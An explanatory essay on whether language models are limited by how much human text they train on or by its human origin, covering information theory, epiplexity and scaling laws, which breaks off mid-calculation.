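# Are large language models limited by how much human text they learn from, or by its being human text?

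## Three explanations for the limits of language models, and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage continues. Developers build one by training a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the models' abilities as "jagged": the same systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, but still state falsehoods and do worse in languages with little presence online.

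Researchers disagree about why language models are limited. One explanation is that the models have had too little human text to learn from, in which case the remedy is more text. Another is that human text can teach only what people put into it, in which case more of it would not help, and the models need data from experiments, simulations or proof checkers. A third is that the problem lies in how the models learn, which calls for a better training method. These explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a laboratory that runs short of human text and turns to something else changes both the amount and the source of its data at once.

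### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token in English is about 0.8 of a word. At each point in a passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Norway is", a good model might give "Oslo" a probability of 0.9. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.01. The loss on a long text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in small steps to lower the loss. Developers can use trillions of tokens because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

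This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a request, a base model tends to continue writing the request instead of fulfilling it (Bowman, 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). Later stages change this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on worked examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from a verifier, which is a check outside the model, such as a proof checker, software tests or the rules of a game.

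Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the relative sizes of the training stages, because its makers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. For the reasoning version, they fine-tuned on examples with long model-written chains of reasoning, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. They also released RL-Zero, a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so that others can study how the base model's data affect the result.

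Almost all of Olmo 3's training tokens come from pretraining, and in that sense language models learn mainly from what people wrote. But the 100-billion-token middle stage, which comes before the base model is finished, already includes reasoning traces and instruction examples. Even a base model from 2025 is therefore an imperfect example of learning from human text alone, and a finished system is a much worse one.

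### Three hypotheses that could each be false

The data-quantity hypothesis is the claim that a given limit exists because there is too little human text, so more text of the same kind would lift it. Interest in the hypothesis comes largely from a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will be training on roughly all usable public human text between 2026 and 2032. But the forecast is about supply, and text could run out even if a shortage of it had never limited models. The hypothesis would be wrong about a particular limit if training a large enough model on much more human text left that limit unchanged.

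The data-provenance hypothesis holds that a given limit exists because the data comes from humans, so more human data would not lift it but data from another source could. In *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024) gave one of the strongest versions of this view. They imagined a model trained on the whole internet, all text ever written and everything anyone ever said. They allowed that it might outsmart every person who ever lived, but argued that its reasoning would stay on a scale comparable with human reasoning, just as a perfect model of songbird language would have difficulty explaining relativity. The analogy is questionable because human text, unlike birdsong, is full of measurements and proofs, and the dispute is over whether a model can learn from these to surpass the people who recorded them. Körber and his co-authors also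 tied their conclusion to current training methods, so the cause could be how the model learns rather than where its data comes from. The hypothesis is wrong about a given limit if more human text lifts it or if suitable data from another source fails to.

According to the learner hypothesis, a given limit comes from the architecture, objective or training method, regardless of the amount or source of the data. The best-known argument for it compares models with people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a pretrained model and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He accepted that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement,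 but thought this a weak explanation for mathematics and coding, because those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. However, a teenager has also spent fifteen years looking, handling things and seeing what happens, so teenagers and models differ in the source of their data as well as in how they learn.

A cleaner test holds the data fixed and changes only the method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 million tokens of web text and assumes unlimited computing power. The standard recipe, repeating the data and enlarging the model, eventually made the loss worse because the models began to memorize. Much stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the model's weights small), combined with averaging the outputs of many separately trained models, lowered the loss so far that the standard recipe would need an estimated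 5.17 times as much data to match it. However, 200 million tokens is roughly a thirty-thousandth of what Olmo 3 was trained on, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scale rests on extrapolation.

Strictly speaking, that experiment does not even favour the learner hypothesis over the data-quantity hypothesis. It found that the better method was equivalent to five times more text, so adding that much text would presumably have brought the same improvement. Success with a better method therefore cannot refute the data-quantity hypothesis. But if changing only the data removes a limit, the learner hypothesis is wrong about that limit.

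### What "limit" means

All three definitions speak of "a given limit", and much of the disagreement comes from people who have different limits in mind.

The lowest reachable loss is the easiest to measure. Some of the loss can never go away. If a text reports the toss of a fair coin, no model can average less than 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on that word, whatever it has read. Above this floor, data and method both count. For their regularized recipe on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

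loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, in billions. The formula gives 3.60 for a model of 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one of 1.4 billion, and however large the model grows it never gets below 3.43. That looks like a hard limit of the text. Yet an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, with their outputs averaged, would reach 3.34 on the same tokens by the same kind of estimate, and 3.27 after retuning. A measured loss floor belongs to a body of text and a training method together.

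Loss only loosely tracks a model's skill on known tasks, those where people already have the answers, as in an examination. Bowman described how OpenAI forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of the resources, while particular skills appeared abruptly and at scales that nobody had predicted. More text can therefore lower the loss without improving a given skill for a long time. The provenance hypothesis can also be false for loss and true for skill, at least while the model only imitates. By 2023, Bowman reported, language models already seemed much better than people at predicting the next word, so human authorship did not limit them to human-level loss. But predicting human writing well includes predicting its mistakes, just as a perfect predictor of a weak chess player's moves would reproduce the player's blunders.

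The remaining sense is the ability to find what no author knew. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. This standard is easier to meet than it may sound. In the paper's experiments, people had found the right answers by the time of the test, but after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have read them. And a statement can be new to everyone without requiring a new source, if one author knew half of it and another knew the rest.

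Claims about this last kind of limit also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight among those most experts agreed AI could not solve. By November, Uzunoglu and colleagues had noted that leading models had contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. Those models had been through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so their results show that the limit can move but not which part of their training moved it.

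### How much the provenance hypothesis claims

The mildest objection to learning from human text is that it contains human errors, which a model picks up. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of an agent that learns from the thinking of 5,000 years ago and so explains physical events by spirits. Hardly anyone disputes that the text contains errors, but it is less clear that a model must repeat them. Bowman cites evidence that models can tell common misconceptions from true facts, even though they learn from text that contains both.

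A stronger version is the imitation ceiling, the claim that a model trained to match human text cannot do better than the people who wrote it. Whether this is true depends on which people are meant. A model could beat the average author and lose to the best one, or it could match the best author in each subject and so beat every individual overall. Bowman gives two reasons to expect models to surpass people. Models read far more than any person, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers that no human had to demonstrate. Only the wider reading counts against the imitation ceiling, because a model trained with reinforcement learning is not just imitating.

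In its strongest form, the hypothesis says that a model can recombine the ideas in its text, perhaps brilliantly, but cannot form an idea that the text lacks. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) sets out the reasoning: scientists acquire concepts by dealing with the world and then encode them in words and symbols, and a language model receives only the words and symbols. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) similarly argues that models cannot produce new axioms, but he blames their lack of sensory grounding. His explanation is partly about the data and partly about the kind of system that learns from it.

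One version can be true without the others. Körber and colleagues reject a ceiling at the level of the individual but assert one at the level of the species. Silver and Sutton hold all three versions in some form, and in the same paragraph they add that good human data is nearly used up. That last point is about the amount of data, while their claim that breakthroughs lie outside existing human data doesn't depend on how much text is available.

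### Which data counts as human

Text that people wrote is the clear case, although its content comes from the world as well as from people. Sutskever, in the interview with Patel, called it "the whole world as projected by people onto text". For example, much of the content of a printed table of star positions is determined by where the stars are.

Text written by language models is harder to classify. The word "synthetic" does not help, because people use it for the output of both language models and ordinary programs. When a model that learned from human text writes training text, the result is still indirectly human text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related point about distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot directly improve the best models. If someone filters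 a model's output with a verifier and keeps only what passes, the selection adds information from outside the model, even though the model wrote the text.

Models can also learn from data that no author composed. Some of it is procedural, generated by simple rules. A cellular automaton, for example, is a grid whose cells switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. Other data comes from instruments or nature. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on chemical formulas paired with the materials' properties, and on DNA sequences paired with their effect on gene activity. But people chose which materials and sequences to record, and the models had already learned from ordinary text. Data can be more or less independent of people, so researchers need to state how independent theirs is.

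### The experiment that would separate the hypotheses

The natural design is to train four models that differ only in their data. Two learn from human text and two from another source, with one model in each pair getting a small amount of data and the other a large amount. The table shows the pattern each hypothesis predicts for a limit on some task if that hypothesis is the whole explanation.

| Hypothesis | Human, small | Human, large | Other source, small | Other source, large |
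|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-quantity | low | high | low | high |
| Data-provenance | low | low | low or somewhat higher | high |
| Learner | low | low | low | low |

The definition of the data-quantity hypothesis covers only human text, so the data-quantity row also makes the natural assumption that a token is equally useful whatever its source. In the learner row, four low scores can also mean that the other source was useless or that the task has no better answer. Support for the learner hypothesis therefore requires a further run in which changing the training method, but not the data, raises the score.

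Suppose a laboratory wants a model to predict the times of high tide in a harbour. The human text is harbourmasters' logbooks. The other source is automatic tide gauges, whose readings a program writes out in the same form as the logbook entries. The model's score is the percentage of later high tides whose times it predicts to within ten minutes.

| Invented scores | 1 million entries | 100 million entries |
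|---|---|---|
| Harbourmasters' logbooks | 52 | 55 |
| Tide gauges | 54 | 88 |

Here, a hundredfold increase in logbook entries raises the score by 3 points, while the same increase in gauge readings raises it by 34. The data-quantity hypothesis therefore fails for this limit. The learner hypothesis fails too, because the same method reaches 88 on gauge readings. The amount of data still matters, since at one million entries the gauge readings give hardly better results than the logbooks, and a laboratory that stopped there would have concluded that the source makes no difference. A laboratory that compared only the small logbook set with the large gauge set would have seen a 36-point difference, but couldn't have told how much of it came from the amount of data and how much from the source.

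Even the full table supports the provenance hypothesis only if nothing else differs between the rows, and something else nearly always does. The harbourmasters' logbooks may lack the night tides that the gauges record, in which case the gap reflects coverage of the topic. Or the gauges may cover four hundred harbours and the logbooks twenty, in which case the gap reflects diversity. How often facts repeat can matter as well. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data and found that a higher share led to more discoveries in both model families they tried, an effect that diversity could not explain. An experimenter who replaces repetitive human prose with machine readings that never repeat has also changed that share, perhaps without noticing.

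Training on the small and large sets with equal computing power also creates a problem, because the model goes through the small set a hundred times as often. In the standard recipe of Kim and colleagues, too many repetitions made the loss rise. Unless the method is retuned for each cell, a low score on the small set may reflect memorization more than a shortage of information.

Quality is the hardest thing to hold equal, because the usual definition is circular. Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted measure, so they called one data set better than another of similar size if training on it gives higher performance. By that standard, the gauge readings would count as better data if they led to higher scores. Two sources of equal quality would have to produce equal scores, so the experiment could never find a difference. Experimenters can avoid this problem by matching the sources on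 something they can measure before training, such as the rate of errors or duplicates.

An extra run could test whether the logbooks' errors are the problem. The laboratory would keep only entries that a gauge confirms, starting with enough logbooks to leave 100 million words, all still written by harbourmasters. If the score rose to 85, the trouble with the logbooks was their mistakes. That would support the mildest version of the provenance hypothesis but not the stronger ones. A defender of the stronger versions could answer that checking entries against the gauge adds knowledge that no harbourmaster had.

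The same problem arises with AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, and that its reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more through interaction with a proof checker. The amount of data grew a thousandfold, its source changed from people to a program, the proof checker judged the attempts, and the training method changed from imitation to reward. All three hypotheses would have predicted AlphaProof's medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

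## Theoretical arguments about whether a model can learn more than its authors knew

The four-model experiment would be unnecessary if someone could prove that a model can never know more than the people who wrote its text. Two standard results in information theory look like the start of such a proof. Both are correct, but researchers disagree about what they imply for a model that runs on a real computer.

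### The case for a ceiling

One result concerns the model with the lowest possible loss. Let Q(x) be the probability that people write the passage x, and P(x) the probability that the model gives it. For passages X drawn from Q, the model's expected loss is

E[−log P(X)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable human text is to a reader who knows every probability in Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the extra loss from predicting with P instead of Q. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q, so the best possible predictor of human text is the distribution of human text itself, including its mistakes.

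Training a model to predict human text can move it towards common mistakes. Suppose that when people write down the capital of Australia, 60 per cent put Sydney and 40 per cent put Canberra. A model that reproduces these proportions has an average loss of 0.67 on the answer, while a better-informed model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of 2.77, so training would favour the first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes and rejects a conclusion that people often draw from such arguments: that a model cannot learn anything that the process behind its data lacked, so pretraining on human text cannot take AI past human intelligence.

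The other result is the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text that people wrote about it, and Y anything a computer produces from that text, such as a trained model. If the computer has no access to W except through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a witness reports the toss of a fair coin and is wrong one time in ten, the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1, and no analysis of the report can raise that figure.

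Körber and colleagues give a non-mathematical argument for a ceiling. They distinguish quantitative intelligence, which is stored knowledge and the ability to navigate and remix it, from qualitative intelligence, which is the ability to analyse, judge and draw conclusions from unfamiliar material. They accept that models can easily exceed people in quantitative intelligence, and claim only that a model's qualitative intelligence would stay on a scale comparable with people's. As evidence, they point out that reasoning improved only gradually between the first transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) and the models of 2024, although the training data grew by several orders of magnitude. Neither mathematical result supports a claim this specific, because neither includes a measure of intelligence that could show how far ahead of people a model is.

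The data processing inequality is also weaker than it looks. It limits a model to the information in the text, whereas the imitation ceiling limits it to what the authors knew. A million hospital records, each by a doctor who knew only a few of the patients, may reveal a side effect that none of the doctors noticed. In mathematics the inequality sets no limit. Whether a particular number is prime is not a matter of chance, so in Shannon's theory there is no uncertainty to reduce. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero, and a model can derive a new theorem from old ones without violating it.

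*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that the inequality applies only to a closed pipeline, in which nothing related to the original source enters after the data. A verifier opens the pipeline, as does an environment that responds to the model's actions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that more computation can improve a model's access to what its inputs contain, but that new empirical information has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification.

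A narrower limit does remain. If nobody ever recorded the depth of a certain lake, or anything that depends on it, no method of training on text will reveal the depth. The provenance hypothesis is true of such facts, and experimental science needs many of them. But this limits what a model can know about the world, and Körber and colleagues made a claim about how well it can reason.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

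The argument about the lowest loss has a different weakness. It defines the best predictor by the probabilities it assigns, but working out those probabilities may take more ability than writing the text did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that nothing guarantees a predictor needs only as much intelligence as the writer whose next word it predicts. One of his examples is an online list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors.

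Suppose an author picks two primes at random from the 21 two-digit primes, gets 83 and 97, and multiplies them. The author can write "83 × 97 = 8051" or "8051 = 83 × 97". The table shows the loss on each part of the line for three predictors, all given the author's method of choosing the primes.

| Order on the page and skill of the predictor | Product | First factor | Second factor | Whole line |
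|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors first, can multiply | 0 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 6.09 |
| Product first, can factor | 5.40 | 0.69 | 0 | 6.09 |
| Product first, cannot factor | 5.40 | 3.04 | 0 | 8.44 |

When the two prime factors come before their product, the predictor can only guess them, at a loss of 3.04 (the logarithm of 21) each, but it can then calculate the product. When the product comes first, the only uncertainty for a predictor that can factor is which prime the author will write first, which adds a loss of 0.69. A predictor that cannot factor assigns equal probability to all 21 primes, then finds the second by division. Reaching the lowest loss on the second format therefore requires factoring, even though the author only multiplied.

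A model could memorize all 231 products of pairs of two-digit primes, but not the products of primes a thousand digits long. A computer can multiply two such long primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method recovers them from the product in any practical time. A perfect predictor of the author's lists would therefore have an ability that the author lacked. The ability would show when someone typed in a product from elsewhere and the model continued with the factors, but not in text the model wrote on its own, which would look just like the author's.

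Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Scientists learn the results of an experiment by running it, while a model reading their paper has to predict the results section from the text before it. People may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict as it goes along. In each case the model has to make up for lacking something the author had, such as time, an experiment or prior knowledge of the answer.

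The argument is less useful for the question of Australia's capital. To predict who will get the answer wrong, a perfect predictor might well have to represent the true capital separately from what people believe. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play someone who makes errors without being as prone to them herself. But the model would still write "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time, and always choosing its most probable answer would raise that to 100 per cent.

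### People against models at guessing the next token

Early evidence that predicting text and writing it are different skills came from testing people and language models on the same prediction task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the most likely next token at each point in passages of web text, and showed them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29 per cent correct. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model from 2020, scored 56 per cent on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every person. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

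The format may explain some of the gap, because tokens are often fragments of words, which people are not used to guessing. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. Counting correct guesses also ignores confidence, so in a second game 54 people judged which of two candidate tokens was the real one and stated a probability. The loss estimated from their answers was again worse than that of small models. However, people are poor at giving accurate probabilities, and the website offered them only eleven values.

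GPT-2 was one of the models that predicted text better than people, but people still wrote more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely each plausible one is, even when they differ only in details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may also have won because they store more general knowledge than people, and warns that a good next-token predictor can still be bad at planning. So the contest supports Yudkowsky's claim that models can keep improving at the training task past human level, but it also shows that a model that does so can still be worse than people at things they care about.

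### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues reply more generally to the argument for a ceiling. They start from three statements that can be proved in standard information theory but seem to conflict with practice.

1. A deterministic process cannot create information. Yet AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of strategy in its network.
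2. The information in a data set does not depend on the order in which one reads it. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than backwards, and the list of primes is harder to predict with the product first.
3. A model that maximizes the likelihood of its data can at best match the process that generated the data. Yet models seem to learn concepts that the process never used.

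Their explanation is that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. If time is no object, factoring is as easy as multiplying, and a perfect chess strategy is just a consequence of the rules. Real observers run out of time, so the researchers built a limit into the definition. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

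|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits still needed to write down the data with the program's help. If P\* is the program with the smallest total, then

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P\*|, and time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

Epiplexity is the size of the best model the observer can run within its time limit, and it measures the structure in the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A hypothetical example with a million bits of data shows how the time limit changes both.

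| Program | Length | Bits left to write down | Total | Runs in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | yes |
| Uses many recurring patterns | 60,000 | 700,000 | 760,000 | yes |
| Simulates the source exactly | 500 | 200,000 | 200,500 | no |

With unlimited time, the simulation is the best program, and the data contains only 500 bits of structure. Under the time limit, the second program is best and the epiplexity is 60,000 bits, so the observer with less time has to learn more.

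Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because the coin-toss program is the best available. A phrase repeated forever also has almost none. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post on the theory, points out that a short program can try all possible strings and list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts. Mathematics therefore has hardly any structure for an observer with unlimited time, but an observer with limited time would probably need a much longer program that stores the ideas mathematicians use repeatedly.

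The main example of structure not described in the rules comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules cover only a cell and its neighbours, but applying them repeatedly produces recognizable objects, including blocks that stay put and small "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times. An observer with less time has to recognize the gliders and know their speed and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program than applying the rules.

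Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. They tested the idea on rule 54, a simpler system with a single row of cells, by training networks to predict the row 64 steps later. For networks that gave the answer directly, epiplexity rose with the computing budget, presumably because they learned more kinds of moving pattern. Above a certain budget, networks that first wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the short rule itself.

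The researchers proved less than the examples suggest. They assumed, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, they proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. They think there is probably no limit on how much larger the best time-limited model can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved this.

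If the Game of Life is a guide to language models, human authors correspond to the rules and their text to the grid. A model could then find patterns in the text that no author knowingly put there. This is a good argument against the view that matching a distribution means copying the process behind it. It is weaker against the strongest form of the provenance hypothesis, because gliders appear visibly and repeatedly on the grid, while nothing in the analogy suggests that an undiscovered law of physics leaves similar traces in what people have written.

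### Measuring structure in real data

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as stand-ins and estimate epiplexity from the training run. The simpler of their two estimates is

S ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)),

where Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished model. On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Say the loss averages 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.1 over four successive stretches of a million tokens and ends at 3.0. The differences are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 3.6 million in natural units, or about 650 kilobytes of learned structure. On noise the loss never falls and the area is zero, while on a repeated phrase it falls at once and the area is tiny.

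The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. Their stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives a figure several times smaller. Both methods rank data sets by amount of structure in mostly the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

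Three cellular automata with almost identical programs gave very different results when networks had to predict a row of cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces regular stripes, which the networks learned quickly, so its data had little epiplexity (learnable structure) and little randomness. The networks could predict rule 30's output no better than chance, and it had almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 had a good deal of both epiplexity and randomness. Producing the data took the same amount of computation in all three cases, so the differences came from the kind of computation.

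Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of three kinds of real-world data: web text, chess games and small images. Web text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, and images had the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Text also came first in a rougher estimate for a trillion tokens, based on published formulas for how loss falls with more data. In that estimate, given unlimited computing power, learnable structure grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.715, so doubling the amount of text adds about 64 per cent more structure. This fits the data-quantity hypothesis, as long as the extra structure is useful.

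The chess experiment is more relevant to the dispute because it kept the amount and source of the data the same. One group of models read the moves of each game followed by the final position, which can be worked out by playing through the moves. The other group read the final position first and had to infer how the players had reached it. The second order led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the models that had read the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Both groups had learned from the same human games, so the weaker models were not limited by the number of games or by the fact that people had played them.

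### An incentive to learn is not success in learning

Both replies show that a model could lower its loss by learning something its authors did not know, but not that it will. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT would obviously not manage to factor large numbers. One reader commented on his essay that the best possible loss reveals little about the loss a particular system can reach. Others observed that nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. If so, text prediction is not unusual in leaving such room.

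Finzi and colleagues measured how quickly the difficulty can grow. They borrow an example from a talk by Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery and must name the culprit before the text reveals it. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, so only the reader has to reason from clues to culprit. In the experiment, a program started from 32 random cells and applied rule 30 four times. The network was given the starting cells with up to five hidden, and had to predict the result. It learned to infer the hidden cells, which the generating program never did, and its loss reached the theoretical minimum. But the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every combination, and that method would be infeasible with a few hundred hidden cells.

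A second experiment used an easier problem. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network received the table with some columns missing. The network learned the best strategy, which was to use the columns it had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network received all of it or none. So models can exceed the process that made their data where an efficient shortcut exists, but we cannot tell from theory which unsolved scientific problems have one.

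The incentive can also be very small. In the example with two-digit primes, learning to factor lowers the loss on the first factor by 2.35. If such a factor makes up one token in a million, the average loss falls by only about two millionths, and a network of limited size would reduce its loss more by using its parameters for something else. More text of the same kind would give the network more examples but would not change the proportion.

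### More structure is not always the structure a task needs

The case for epiplexity as a measure of useful data depends on transfer, meaning that what a model learns from one kind of data helps it with another. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any particular task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested" and tests it by training a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and medical papers. The epiplexity of the text had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven standard tests, which is of borderline statistical significance with only five data points. Models trained on general web text may also score well simply because that text resembles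 the tests.

Su and colleagues then chose data during training for its expected epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy rose slightly, from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best earlier method. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) also reported mixed results, with very small models that trained on the output of computer programs before they saw any human text. Across a wide range of programs, models trained on those with higher epiplexity tended to predict human text better. The measure was less reliable within a single search for good programs. In two of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one but led to worse predictions.

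In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two training sets, one with more total structure and the other with more structure useful for the test task. Every training sequence had a long background of nested, repetitive patterns, followed by a few symbols for whether two items belonged to the same group. Data set A had a richer background than data set B, but the grouping was informative in only 10 per cent of A's sequences, compared with 95 per cent of B's. Li's measure of learned structure was higher for A in every run, yet in two of three runs the models trained on B were better at the grouping task when the background changed.

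This result does not refute epiplexity itself, however, because Li's measure was essentially the lowest loss the model reached, and Finzi and colleagues' chess models show that loss and epiplexity can lead to opposite conclusions. But any measure that ignores the task has the same underlying problem, because a model can always use its capacity to learn regularities that the task does not need. Human text may have the most learnable structure of any data yet measured, and much of that structure could still be as irrelevant to a scientist's unsolved problem as Li's background patterns were to the task.

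## Evidence from scaling: how much more human text would help

Researchers can measure how much a model gains from extra human text, which theory cannot settle. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve to the losses, and use that curve, called a scaling law, to predict the loss of a larger training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens of text.

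### The scaling formula

The formula predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as the entropy of natural text. It corresponds to H(Q) in the argument for a ceiling. The model term, A/N^α, is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of limited size falls short of the ideal predictor. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss that comes from having seen only D tokens, each of them once.

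For loss, the data-quantity hypothesis is about the data term. More text shrinks only this term, so the hypothesis matters to the extent that the term is still large.

In 2022, the gain from more text was large. Developers had been building ever bigger models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in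 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, after training on almost five times as much text. This is probably the clearest success of the data-quantity hypothesis, although the comparison was not perfectly controlled because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Chinchilla scored 91 per cent to Gopher's 84 in high-school government and politics, but did slightly worse than Gopher in college mathematics, formal logic and econometrics. Those subjects have only about a hundred questions each, so the drops may be due to chance.

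*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants in DeepMind's formula. It recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorts the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The refit gave β = 0.366 and agreed with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The practical advice still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

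### Ten times more text

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer could train on 150 trillion instead. With the original constants, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is

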